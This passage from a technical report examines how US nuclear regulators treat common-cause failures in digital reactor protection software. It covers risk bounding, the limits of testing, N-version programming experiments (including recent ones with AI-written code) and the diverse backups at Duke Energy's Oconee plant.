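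For the most important systems, the request covered only arguments about consequences, in which the applicant assumes that the software fails and calculates how much worse off the plant would be. The staff would not approve a numerical argument that good design had made the failure less likely, because plant risk models leave out many details of digital hardware and software, and analysts cannot use them to compare how much different design techniques reduce risk. If experience ever gave the staff confidence in the probabilities, they would tell the commissioners before accepting arguments based on them.

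NEI also wanted risk to determine which displays and manual controls a plant needs in its control room. Dorman called this impractical, because operators without independent displays and controls could not run the critical safety functions by hand after a software failure. Plant owners could still request exemptions case by case.

### The advisory committee and the vote

In its letter *SECY-22-0076* (2022), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the approach reasonable but worried that readers would think it repealed earlier guidance. The 1993 proposal had included detailed paragraphs on wiring the manual controls, and the Commission had kept those paragraphs as general guidance, but the 2022 paper did not repeat them.

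The committee listed several failures that software makes possible: a processor that locks up silently, an unused function that runs unintentionally, and a program that runs out of time before processing every safety function. It considered a sound design with independent divisions the main protection against these. It also wanted operators to have a manual way, independent of software, to start critical functions. It asked the Commission to confirm that any part of the 1993 policy the new one did not change still applied.

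The commissioners voted in writing and approved the proposal, with edits, on May 25, 2023. The NRC's *VR-SECY-22-0076* (2023), the voting record, came out the same day. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* shows what they changed:

| Subject | Staff's proposal | Commission's version |
|---|---|---|
| Method of analysis | Best-estimate or risk-informed | Either, or both |
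| Guidance named as an example | Regulatory Guide 1.174 | Adds Regulatory Guide 1.233, for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant |
| Outcome of the assessment | "May" demonstrate that the failure is prevented, mitigated or not risk significant | "Must" demonstrate it |
| Manual controls and displays | For critical safety functions | For "risk-informed" critical safety functions, or a different approach if the plant is as safe |

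With the last edit, the Commission gave NEI much of what the staff had refused. The policy itself now lets a plant propose something other than control-room displays and controls. The change from "may" to "must" tightened the policy, because an applicant now has to show that at least one of the options listed by the staff holds.

In July 2023 Veil (2023), who directed the NRC's reactor regulation office, gave the assurance that the advisory committee had asked for, writing in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation* that the unchanged parts of the 1993 policy were still in effect. The memo's example was the Commission's direction that diverse displays and manual controls do not have to be hardwired, though the committee would probably have chosen a different one.

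The commissioners also gave the staff a year to finish the guidance. According to the NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076 Digital I&C Guidance Development* (2023), slides from a public meeting that July, the staff considered writing a new regulatory guide and reviewing industry guidance, but decided they could not finish either in a year. They revised their own review guidance instead and kept talking to the industry about NEI 20-07. The deadline may be one reason the NRC still has not endorsed NEI's method.

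No plant appears to have used the new path publicly for a protection system since then. The arithmetic suggests one reason why.

### Bounding the failure

The staff's answer to the missing probability is bounding, which means using a value so pessimistic that the true one is very unlikely to be worse. The most pessimistic possible value is 1, which assumes that the software fails whenever the plant needs it. The NRC's *BTP 7-19* (2024), the current review guidance, describes the calculation:

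1. The applicant starts from a risk study that meets the NRC's standards and reflects the plant as it is.
2. The applicant adds the software failure to the study. This can mean modeling the digital system in detail or using a surrogate event, a single stand-in that disables everything the failure could disable.
3. Analysts calculate the core-damage frequency with the failure's probability set to 0, and again with it set to 1 or to a lower value that the applicant can justify as conservative.
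4. They compare the difference with the thresholds in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers risk-informed changes to a plant's license.

A failure is not risk significant if it adds less than one core-damage accident per million reactor-years and less than one large early release of radioactivity per ten million. Ordinary good design and testing are enough for such a failure. If the failure is risk significant, the applicant has to either provide a diverse backup or show that its other measures are adequate, with stronger evidence for larger increases in risk.

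Suppose that the plant needs the software once a year and that an existing backup fails once in 100 demands. If losing both always damages the core, the added core-damage frequency is

F = (demands per year) × (chance the software fails) × (chance the backup fails)

With an assumed software failure probability of 0.001, F is 0.00001 a year, and with 0.0001 it is 0.000001. Both results fall on a boundary in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The NRC normally rejects license changes that add more than 0.00001 a year and treats increases below 0.000001 as very small. A tenfold change in a number that nobody can check therefore moves the plant from one boundary to the other, although an increase of exactly 0.000001 would still not count as very small.

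The same formula gives very different answers for a rare accident, such as a pipe break that happens once in 10,000 years:

| Assumed chance that the software fails | Added risk, one demand a year | Added risk, one demand in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.000000001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0000000001 |

For the yearly demand, assuming that the software is certain to fail gives a result 10,000 times the threshold. To pass, the backup would have to fail less than once in a million demands, which is as hard to prove for the backup as for the software. For the pipe break, the plant is at the threshold even under this most pessimistic assumption, and it would pass with a slightly better backup. If the break happened less than once in a million years, the plant would pass with no backup.

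Bounding therefore helps most with rare accidents. This could matter a lot to an owner, because a large pipe break leaves operators little time to act and may be the event that would otherwise require an automatic backup. Bounding helps much less with common events such as turbine trips, where the plant passes only because it has another means of shutting down or cooling the reactor. If that means is diverse from the software, the plant could usually have used it to satisfy the older policy.

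The calculation also puts new equipment at a disadvantage. As the NRC describes it, the baseline is typically a plant where the software common-cause failure never happens, so the owner gets no credit for removing old relays that might have failed more often. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a digital trip system would fail about a third as often as the analog one, but its software would still count as added risk.

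NEI also objected that risk studies of fires already contain conservative assumptions, and that adding a software failure probability at or near 1 could skew the results. It expected the industry to start with a value of 1 anyway, but wanted the option of using justified realistic values where the conservative assumptions accumulated. The NRC refused. An applicant who proposes a conservative value below 1 must show that the plant would still have adequate defense in depth and examine how much the result depends on the assumption.

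### What a small number does not settle

Even when the risk increase is well below the threshold, Regulatory Guide 1.174 also requires a change to comply with the regulations, preserve defense in depth and safety margins, and include monitoring afterwards. The NRC lists seven considerations for defense in depth, one of which is to preserve adequate protection against common-cause failures. The owner has to judge whether the change introduces a new cause of such failures, makes an existing cause more likely, or weakens a defense against one.

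The owner also has to look for new coupling factors, the features that let a single cause affect several copies of a component. Identical software in four divisions is a coupling factor almost by definition. An owner who replaces relays with such software therefore has to identify some defense, whatever the risk estimate. The NRC wants this judgment to be partly qualitative because risk models include only some types of common-cause failure.

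The guide also allows an owner to compensate for missing equipment with procedures and training, but not to rely on them excessively. An owner who wanted to replace an automatic backup with faster operator action would have to justify the change separately from the core-damage figure.

Analysts must also decide which failure to bound, and the NRC warns that the complete loss of a function may not be the worst case. In its example, one division of an emergency cooling system starts by mistake while the displays show a successful start. Operators might need longer to recognize and correct this than a total failure to start. In that case, setting the probability of total failure to 1 would not bound the risk.

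Combining functions on one platform makes this harder. Suppose the backup in the worked example is a set of pumps, and the new digital platform also sends the signal that starts them. A platform failure would then disable both the main function and the backup. With one demand a year and a software failure probability of 0.0001, the added risk would be 0.0001 a year, a hundred times the figure for an independent backup. Reviewers are therefore supposed to check that the surrogate event covers everything that depends on the platform, including the operators' ability to act. For example, a failure of digital alarms might leave operators unaware that they need to act, even if it disables no protective function. In that case the analyst can assume that the operators fail to act, or recalculate their chance of error and justify the new figure.

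The staff distinguish the risk significance of a software failure from that of the system it affects. Losing several functions to one defect can matter a good deal even if losing any one of them would matter little, so an owner cannot just add up the importance of each.

### What operating records can show

If 1 is too pessimistic for common events, owners need evidence for a lower number, and operating experience is the natural source. EPRI has reviewed the operating record of digital systems in US plants, and the Nuclear Energy Agency collected reports from several countries in a database called COMPSIS. Both efforts predate Dorman's paper and its conclusion that there was too little experience.

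One difficulty is that estimating a failure probability requires both the number of failures and the number of demands, and event reports usually omit the latter. Ten failures in 1,000 demands and ten in a million look the same in a list of events.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a "common-cause failure" in such a list. Technicians might find the same defect in all four divisions during a test, before any plant condition has triggered it. The defect might disable two divisions while the other two still work. Or all the copies might fail when the plant needs them. Only the last is the event in the worked example. Counting every shared defect would make software look much more dangerous than it has been, but an analyst who counted only actual losses of function might find no events and would have to decide what to conclude from that.

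The record also captures some failures better than others. The NRC points out that operators normally notice a spurious actuation because they see the pumps start or the valves move. A failure to act stays hidden until the plant or a test demands the action. Even a real demand may not reveal it, since nobody counted the first failure of Salem's trip breakers until a second one followed.

Even if the record were complete, and 100 reactors running the same software each had one real demand a year for ten years without a shared failure, the record would not show whether the added risk is below the threshold. After those 1,000 clean demands, an engineer could be 95 percent confident that the failure probability is below about 0.003. In the worked example, this gives an added risk of up to 0.00003 a year, 30 times the threshold.

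Real fleets provide weaker evidence than that, because plants that buy the same digital platform may run different programs on it. Reliable operation at one plant provides evidence about the shared operating software and hardware, but little about another plant's trip logic.

### The limits of testing

Testing can generate demands much faster than plant operation can. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure probability is below *p*, engineers need about 3/*p* tests without a failure. In the worked example that means about 30,000 tests, or three million if there is no backup.

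If one test fails and engineers leave the program unchanged, they need about 47,000 tests in total to support the same failure probability of 0.0001. Strictly speaking, if they correct the defect, they have to start the tests again.

Analysts sometimes use Bayes' theorem to get more out of a short record by combining it with their prior beliefs. The result depends heavily on those beliefs. Suppose one analyst starts by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* demands without a failure, the mean estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), so it takes 9,998 demands to bring it down to 0.0001. A colleague gives the program an even chance of containing no defect that any demand could trigger, and otherwise starts from the same assumption. Her mean estimate is 1/(*n* + 2)², which reaches 0.0001 after 98 demands.

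Both analysts calculated correctly, and a clean record is consistent with both starting assumptions. The second analyst's assumption is plausible, since a short, carefully written program may well have no such defect. But she needed only a hundredth as much evidence, entirely because of an opinion she held before the first test. After 1,000 clean demands, the more cautious analyst would still give only about an even chance that the next 1,000 would be clean.

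The NRC will let testing remove a failure from consideration altogether, but on terms that few protection systems could meet. The tests have to cover:

- every possible combination and sequence of inputs
- for analog inputs, the whole operating range and the defined conditions beyond either end of it
- every path through the program's logic
- every change from one mode of operation to another

Exhaustive testing might be possible for a simple device with a few on-off inputs, but a program that reads ten measurements has far too many input combinations. Even exhaustive testing would not expose a mistake in the specification, because the testers take their expected answers from it.

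### Idaho's attempt to calculate it

Idaho National Laboratory has tried to model what testing and experience cannot measure. Its researchers estimate failure probabilities for hardware and software, combine them into a probability for the whole trip system, and put that into a plant risk study to see how much the core-damage frequency changes. They can then compare designs, such as two divisions with four, or analog equipment with digital or a mixture. They can also compare removing every possible shared failure with removing only those that matter most. Dorman pointed out that existing plant models are too coarse for this kind of analysis, and the work addresses that gap.

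A central input to the risk estimates is the fraction of a component's failures that would affect all its copies at once. One Idaho case study put this fraction at 0.429 for software and 0.045 for hardware.

The software figure is enough to change the result in the worked example. Suppose the program in a single division fails once in 10,000 demands. If every such failure is shared, the added risk is 0.000001 a year, which does not pass. If 42.9 percent are shared, it is 0.00000043, which passes. With the lower fraction, the owner needs about 13,000 tests without a failure instead of about 30,000.

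Analysts usually estimate such fractions by scoring a design on factors such as separation, testing and staff training, because there are too few real failures to count. The third digit in 0.429 therefore means very little. It is also not obvious that the fraction should be so far below 1 for identical software. Some defects would affect only one or two divisions, because the divisions sample their sensors at slightly different moments and their calibrations differ a little. But in the hypothetical case of the discarded pressure readings, all four fail together, because the pressure stays in the wrong range for all of them.

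The uncertainty in the fraction is still small compared with the uncertainty in the failure probability it multiplies. Raising the fraction from 0.429 to 1 a little more than doubles the result, while the estimated probability that a given program fails at all might be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. The same shortage of failure data affects any method for estimating that probability.

The usefulness of Idaho's numbers depends on what a plant wants to do with them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a digital trip system would fail 1.3 times in a million demands. With one demand a year and no backup, the added risk would be 0.0000013 a year, slightly over the threshold. An owner who believed the estimate might reasonably argue that a modest improvement would make any backup unnecessary. But if the true failure rate were ten times the estimate, the added risk would be 13 times the threshold.

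With a backup that fails once in 100 demands, the added risk is only 0.000000013 a year. That estimate could be ten or even 70 times too low and the plant would still pass. A rough model is therefore good enough for a plant with a backup, but not nearly good enough for one without. The NRC's staff make roughly the same distinction.

That margin exists only if the backup fails independently of the software. If the backup also failed in a tenth of the cases in which the software did, the added risk would be about 11 times as high.

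## Whether separately written software fails independently

Nobody has measured how often a real reactor's protection software and its backup fail together. Researchers have measured joint failures of smaller programs in experiments on N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to one specification and a computer runs them all and compares or votes on the outputs. Chen and Avizienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed this method in the 1970s as a software counterpart to redundant hardware.

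Advocates expected programmers who worked separately to make unrelated mistakes, which would let engineers multiply the programs' failure probabilities. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was running two different programs in the A310's flap controls, and the Swedish railways were doing the same for signaling around Gothenburg. Researchers had also proposed pairs of programs for shutting down reactors, but no experiment had properly tested whether such programs fail independently.

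### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes as points on a plane, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The problem came from another team's earlier experiment, and Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove the ambiguities that team had run into.

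The students worked alone and could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared its 241 results per case with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Any difference counted as a failure.

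The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the cases. The average was 702 failures per million cases.

Knight and Leveson then worked out how many joint failures independence would predict. If version *i* fails with probability *pᵢ*, the chance that no version fails on a given case is

P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

The chance that two or more versions fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails. If the versions failed independently, their observed failure rates would give about 127 such cases in a million. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. Their test statistic was 100.5, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99 percent confidence.

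At least three versions also failed together on 704 of the million cases, whereas this would be expected on fewer than one case if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two cases.

For a main system and its backup, the figure that matters most is the overlap between two versions. Averaged over all 351 possible pairs, the published counts give these joint failures per million cases:

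| Pair | Joint failures per million |
|---|---|
| Two identical copies of an average version | 702 |
| Two different versions | 13 |
| Two different versions, if they failed independently | 0.4 |

Using a second version instead of a second copy therefore cut joint failures by a factor of about 54. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been nearly 2,000.

### The mistakes the programmers shared

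Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half appeared in more than one program. The shared faults were mostly subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision it gives the wrong answer in borderline cases.

Another condition required the program to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot to check for 180. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. The first version also failed in all 37 cases where the second did.

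Failures overlapped as strongly between universities as within them. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that also appeared in other programs.

Some programs failed together even though their faults looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined these faults in detail in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. The faults were connected by what the programs had to compute for a particular input. Two teams can therefore make different mistakes and still fail on the same demand, so a reviewer who compares the source code of two systems line by line might miss the risk that both will fail together.

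### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They called the programming casual, the acceptance tests too short and the problem too small. Their main evidence was an experiment at UCLA in which six teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages. The 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

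In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults rather than joint failures and had never tested for independence. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification dictated so many algorithms and variables that the designs were practically the same. They pointed out that their own students' programs were more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published.

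The reply is convincing about what the UCLA experiment could show, but it does not rule out that a better process would reduce the overlap. There is some evidence that a better process does. According to Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, a 2005 experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk showed that better training, a stable specification and cleaner procedures can drastically reduce joint failures.

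More testing alone may not prevent separately written versions from failing together. In a 1988 experiment with eight versions of a program, Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused joint failures. Testers probably overlook the same unusual cases as programmers do.

### Why hard inputs defeat independence

The students wrote their programs without copying from each other, but Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained why separately written programs can still fail together in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered all the programmers who might write a program to a given specification. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the proportion of those programmers whose program would fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is.

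Averaging θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the failure rate *p* of a typical version:

*p* = E[θ]

Now pick two programmers at random. They work separately, so the chance that both programs fail on the particular input *x* is θ(*x*) × θ(*x*). Averaging over all inputs gives the chance that both fail on a random demand:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ)

The last step follows from the definition of variance. If failures were independent, the figure would be *p*², so the true figure exceeds this by the variance of the difficulty. A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications, because most inputs are easy for everyone.

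Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that each version fails on 1 percent of the hard ones, and that no version ever fails on the rest. The failure rate of one version is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If two versions failed independently, they would fail together on one input in 100 million. But both can fail only on a hard input, and there each has a 1 percent chance, so they fail together at a rate of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is 100 times as often.

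Concentrating the difficulty makes the error larger, even if each version is as reliable as before:

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a version fails on a hard input | Failures of one version per million | Joint failures of two versions per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.01% | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 100 | 100 |

In the bottom row, two separately written versions are no better than two copies. This happens when a shared specification contains a mistake, such as the omitted accident in the earlier hypothetical case, because θ is then close to 1 for that accident.

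The 1986 results fit this explanation well. An average pair failed together 13 times per million. The product of the failure rates accounts for only 0.4 of those failures, and the variance accounts for the rest.

Adding versions to a vote helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails about twice in 10,000 runs and the goal is fewer than one failure in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but under their model it takes seventeen. Adding versions can even do harm, because on an input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong, a larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely. This cannot happen when either of two systems can trip the reactor by itself, since a faulty backup cannot outvote a correct main system, though it can still cause a spurious actuation.

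The model describes the average over all the pairs of programs that might have been built, but a regulator reviewing one plant's design has to judge a single pair, whose programs may have nearly all of their dangerous inputs in common, or none. Testing can't confirm the level of reliability that regulators care about, since confirming a rate below one joint failure in 100 million demands would take about 300 million tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for such systems, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

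### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, allowed the teams to use different methods. If method A has difficulty θ_A and method B has θ_B, the chance of a joint failure becomes

P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

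The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In that case, two programs written with the different methods fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the worked example, suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard for method A and a completely different 1 percent are hard for method B. The two programs then never fail together, although independence predicts one joint failure in 100 million. This advantage disappears if just one in a hundred of method A's hard inputs is also hard for method B, because the joint failure rate is then the same one in 100 million. If half of them are, the rate is one in two million.

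The formula also implies that a mixed pair's joint failure rate can't exceed the geometric mean of the rates for two A programs and for two B programs. A mixed pair is therefore never less reliable than the worse of those pairs, but it can be less reliable than the better one. If method B is much less reliable than method A, a designer might do better with two programs from method A.

This theory supports the regulators' preference for differences in function or technology, because these are more likely to change which situations are hard. But it doesn't give the size of the covariance for a particular pair of methods.

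Testing can also make two programs less diverse. If engineers run both on the same test cases and correct whatever fails, each becomes more reliable, but the defects that remain in both are those that these tests cannot reveal. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off between reliability and diversity.

### Experiments with other programs

NASA sponsored a larger study, *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability*, in which four universities produced 20 versions of one program. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. An average version failed on 0.6 percent of about 921,000 simulated inputs, and a vote among three versions failed on 0.02 percent. Independence would have given about 0.01 percent, so the vote failed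 roughly twice as often as independence predicts. In the 1986 experiment, a three-version vote failed nearly 40 times as often as independence predicts. The number of extra failures due to dependence therefore varies a lot from one problem to another.

The nuclear industry ran its own experiment, the Project on Diverse Software, with partners including the British electricity industry's research laboratories and the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Teams in different countries wrote three programs for tripping a reactor when its power rises too high, and the researchers ran the programs side by side and investigated every disagreement. This back-to-back testing takes little effort because nobody has to work out the right answer in advance, but it can't find a mistake that all the programs share. The shared faults came from the requirements given to all the teams. Bishop, one of the researchers,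 later stressed that omissions and ambiguities in specifications are a major source of common faults.

Kelly cited the project as evidence that independence can hold if the developers follow best practice. Three programs form only three pairs, which is too few to support that claim. The result better supports the industry's argument that a second program copies the errors in its requirements. Engineers had also found common faults in systems in service. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper mentions Taylor's finding that about half of Europe's practical redundant software systems had them.

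Online programming contests later supplied much larger samples. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) analyzed tens of thousands of submissions, and Almeida and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2026 with similar results. For the 3n+1 problem, which concerns number sequences, they assembled a pool of human programs that failed on average once in 10,000 tests. Pairs from this pool failed together 168 times less often than single programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the factor would have been 10,000. Pairs in dissimilar languages, such as C++ and Java, generally did better than pairs in the same language.

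### Programs written by AI

N-version programming has always been expensive because each extra version needs another team. AI models can now write a version in minutes, so researchers are again studying whether separately written versions fail independently, this time with far more programs.

In June 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification, the same number of acceptance tests and a million random cases. Five agent systems running 23 models wrote programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. The two experiments compare as follows, with the failure rates for votes given as averages over all possible groups of three:

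| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures per million, one version | 702 | 387 |
| Cases where two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Such cases predicted by independence | about 127 | about 115 |
| Failures per million, vote of three | about 40 | 131 |
| Same vote, if versions failed independently | about 1 | about 0.3 |

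The AI programs were more reliable than the students' programs when used alone, but voting helped them less, cutting their failures by a factor of three, compared with about 18 for the students' programs. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with AI agents is useful. Voting did help, since 68 percent of the three-version groups never failed. But a group usually either worked perfectly or failed on hundreds of cases, and no group failed on more than 419.

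Much of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can enclose the points when they form a long, thin triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. In 81 of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages whose overlap could be calculated, both programs failed on exactly the same cases.

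Comparing angles caused trouble again. Ron and colleagues blame an ambiguity in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson attributed the students' trouble to a weak grasp of numerical analysis. Either way, the same part of the problem was still hard forty years later, as the difficulty model would predict.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of problems by having twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five languages. They compared the improvement from voting with the improvement possible if the versions failed independently. Voting among three versions achieved 43 percent of the possible improvement, and voting among five achieved 44 percent. When one model wrote all the versions, the figures fell to 27 and 24 percent.

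Changing the model helped most, changing the language helped a little, and changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. The programs also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows. This is the more worrying result for protection systems, because they have to work in unusual conditions.

The best mixture of models did not beat the best model alone. The strongest pair solved 97 percent of problems in a vote, while the stronger of the two solved 98 percent by itself. Littlewood and Miller's formula allows for this disadvantage when good and bad methods are mixed. Nogueira and colleagues deliberately left out the largest models, and the models in both studies are older than the best available in late 2026. Newer models would make fewer mistakes, but it is less clear whether they would share a smaller fraction of them. In the contest problems,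 stronger models overlapped less with other models, but programs from any one model still tended to fail together.

Inspecting the code also showed that programs can fail in different ways because of the same mistake. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them failed because of the same misconception.

Almeida and colleagues got more encouraging results by pairing one AI program with one human program written before such models existed. The table shows how many times less often a pair failed than a single program, for two of their three problems:

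| Problem and failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, one in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, a divisibility problem, one in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

In some of the 3n+1 pools, mixed pairs of one human-written and one AI-written program failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. People and AI models apparently found different inputs hard, so the covariance in difficulty was negative. This is rare direct evidence of an effect that Littlewood and Miller said was possible in principle. The programs were very small, though, and the AI models may have seen solutions to the same problems in training.

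The largest ratios in the study deserve less weight. For 3n+1 programs that fail on average once in ten million tests, Almeida and colleagues report improvement factors of about 1,900 for human pairs and 11,500 for AI pairs. But they used 5,000 test cases, so any faulty program fails at least one test in 5,000. At most one program in 2,000 in such a pool can therefore be faulty, and a random pair rarely contains two faulty ones. The improvement factor would be about 2,000 even if every faulty program had the same defect.

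On the remaining problem, which involved factorials, commercial AI models did badly on 98 of the 99 test cases, although people found most of them manageable. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models missed requirements such as the exact output format. If so, a plant that relied on programs from several of those models would have had the same misreading of the specification in each program.

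### What a second program is worth

Different programs usually fail together less often than copies of one program do, but more often than they would if their failures were independent. In *Modeling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) found clear evidence that diversity improves reliability but no agreement on how much, and they considered the assumption of independence untenable. The recent AI experiments have not changed these conclusions.

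The evidence supports Britain's ONR in refusing to multiply the failure probabilities of two computers. It also supports the NRC in accepting a digital backup as a real improvement over more copies of the main system. It is less useful for judging a backup that measures something else, because in nearly all of these experiments every program received the same inputs and had to produce the same outputs. Those experiments didn't test the form of diversity that engineers value most. A backup with its own sensors and a simpler job may well share fewer failures with the main system than the students' programs shared with each other, but no comparable experiment has shown how many fewer.

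In the 1986 data, when one version failed, another picked at random failed on the same case about 1.8 percent of the time. If a protection system fails once in 10,000 demands and its backup also fails in 1.8 percent of those cases, both fail roughly twice in a million demands. That is about 18 times the limit claimed in Sizewell B's safety case, although the second system there contains no software and should share fewer failures with the first.

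## What diverse backups cost

A backup has to be worth its cost, even if it shares few failures with the main system. Campbell told the NRC that the extra equipment, engineering and maintenance for backups had become a barrier to replacing old protection systems. He gave no dollar figures, and the totals that owners have published for their upgrades do not list the backup's cost separately.

The dispute often merges five costs:

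- designing, buying and installing the backup
- analyzing how the plant would cope without its main system, and getting the NRC to accept the analysis
- testing and maintaining the backup, and training operators to use it
- the risk that the backup starts by mistake or complicates the operators' work
- the risk of running old analog equipment for longer, if the other costs put owners off an upgrade

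Only the first three appear directly in a plant's budget. The other two are mainly safety drawbacks and would count against the rule even if backups were free.

### Two backups at Oconee

Duke Energy's Oconee plant in South Carolina, which has three pressurized-water reactors, was the first in the United States to replace its whole protection system with a digital one. Duke sent the NRC its diversity assessment in March 2003. According to *Defense in Depth and Diversity Assessment* (Jones 2003), Duke's engineers assumed that the new software had failed completely and considered 16 events, from a dropped control rod to a large pipe break. The plant's other equipment, or operators acting by hand, could cope with 15 of them. The engineers credited much of this to a diverse scram system that Oconee already had because of the 1984 rule on failed shutdowns.

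The exception was the large pipe break, after which emergency cooling water would arrive too late. To avoid adding a backup, Duke asked the NRC to leave this event out of the assessment. Duke argued that operators would find a small leak before the pipe broke, an argument the NRC had accepted in earlier cases, and that the software was very unlikely to fail at the same time as the pipe.

By January 2008 Duke had dropped this request. In *License Amendment Request for Reactor Protective System/Engineered Safeguards Protective System Digital Upgrade* (Baxter, 2008), it committed to two new backups. One starts the low-pressure cooling pumps after a large break, and the other starts the high-pressure pumps after a small one. Duke's assessment had not called for the second, but Duke agreed to it in an April 2006 telephone call with the NRC because some of the emergency cooling channels shared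 processors with the reactor trip channels.

Both sides can cite this history. The NRC holds that existing equipment or operators can often serve as the backup, and at Oconee they did for 15 of 16 events. But the NRC also obtained a backup that Duke's analysis did not require, and another for an event that Duke considered too unlikely to matter. Under the 2023 policy, Duke could have tried to address the large pipe break with a risk calculation, since bounding the risk helps most with rare accidents.

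Each backup uses ordinary industrial trip units and relays with two-out-of-three voting, and reads the plant's existing pressure sensors through isolators. The backups contain no software and needed no separate power source or special procurement. Nuclear News' *Duke Upgrades to Digital I&C at Oconee* (2011) put the cost of the new digital system at $250 million, apparently for all three reactors. Even at $5 million per backup, which seems generous for trip units and relays, the six backups across the three reactors would have cost $30 million, or 12 percent of that total.

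### Why Oconee took so long

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | Duke submits its diversity assessment and plans the first installation for fall 2004 |
| 2006 | Duke applies for a license amendment, then withdraws the application |
| January 2008 | Duke applies again and asks for approval within a year |
| January 2010 | The NRC approves the upgrade |
| Spring 2011 | Duke installs the system on Unit 1, with the other two units to follow in 2012 and 2013 |

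The first installation came more than six years late. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that Duke withdrew its 2006 application because the vendor, Areva, was still designing the software and hardware, while the NRC wanted to review finished documents. The second application involved 142 submitted documents, 16 supplements and two rounds of questions.

The magazine mainly blamed Duke and Areva, which had departed from long-established NRC guidance without giving the agency enough information to judge their alternatives. Areva, for example, wanted to verify the software with a simulation tool that the NRC had never reviewed. Duke also had to describe how the platform had changed since the NRC approved it in 2000. The NRC contributed too, by issuing new guidance during the review.

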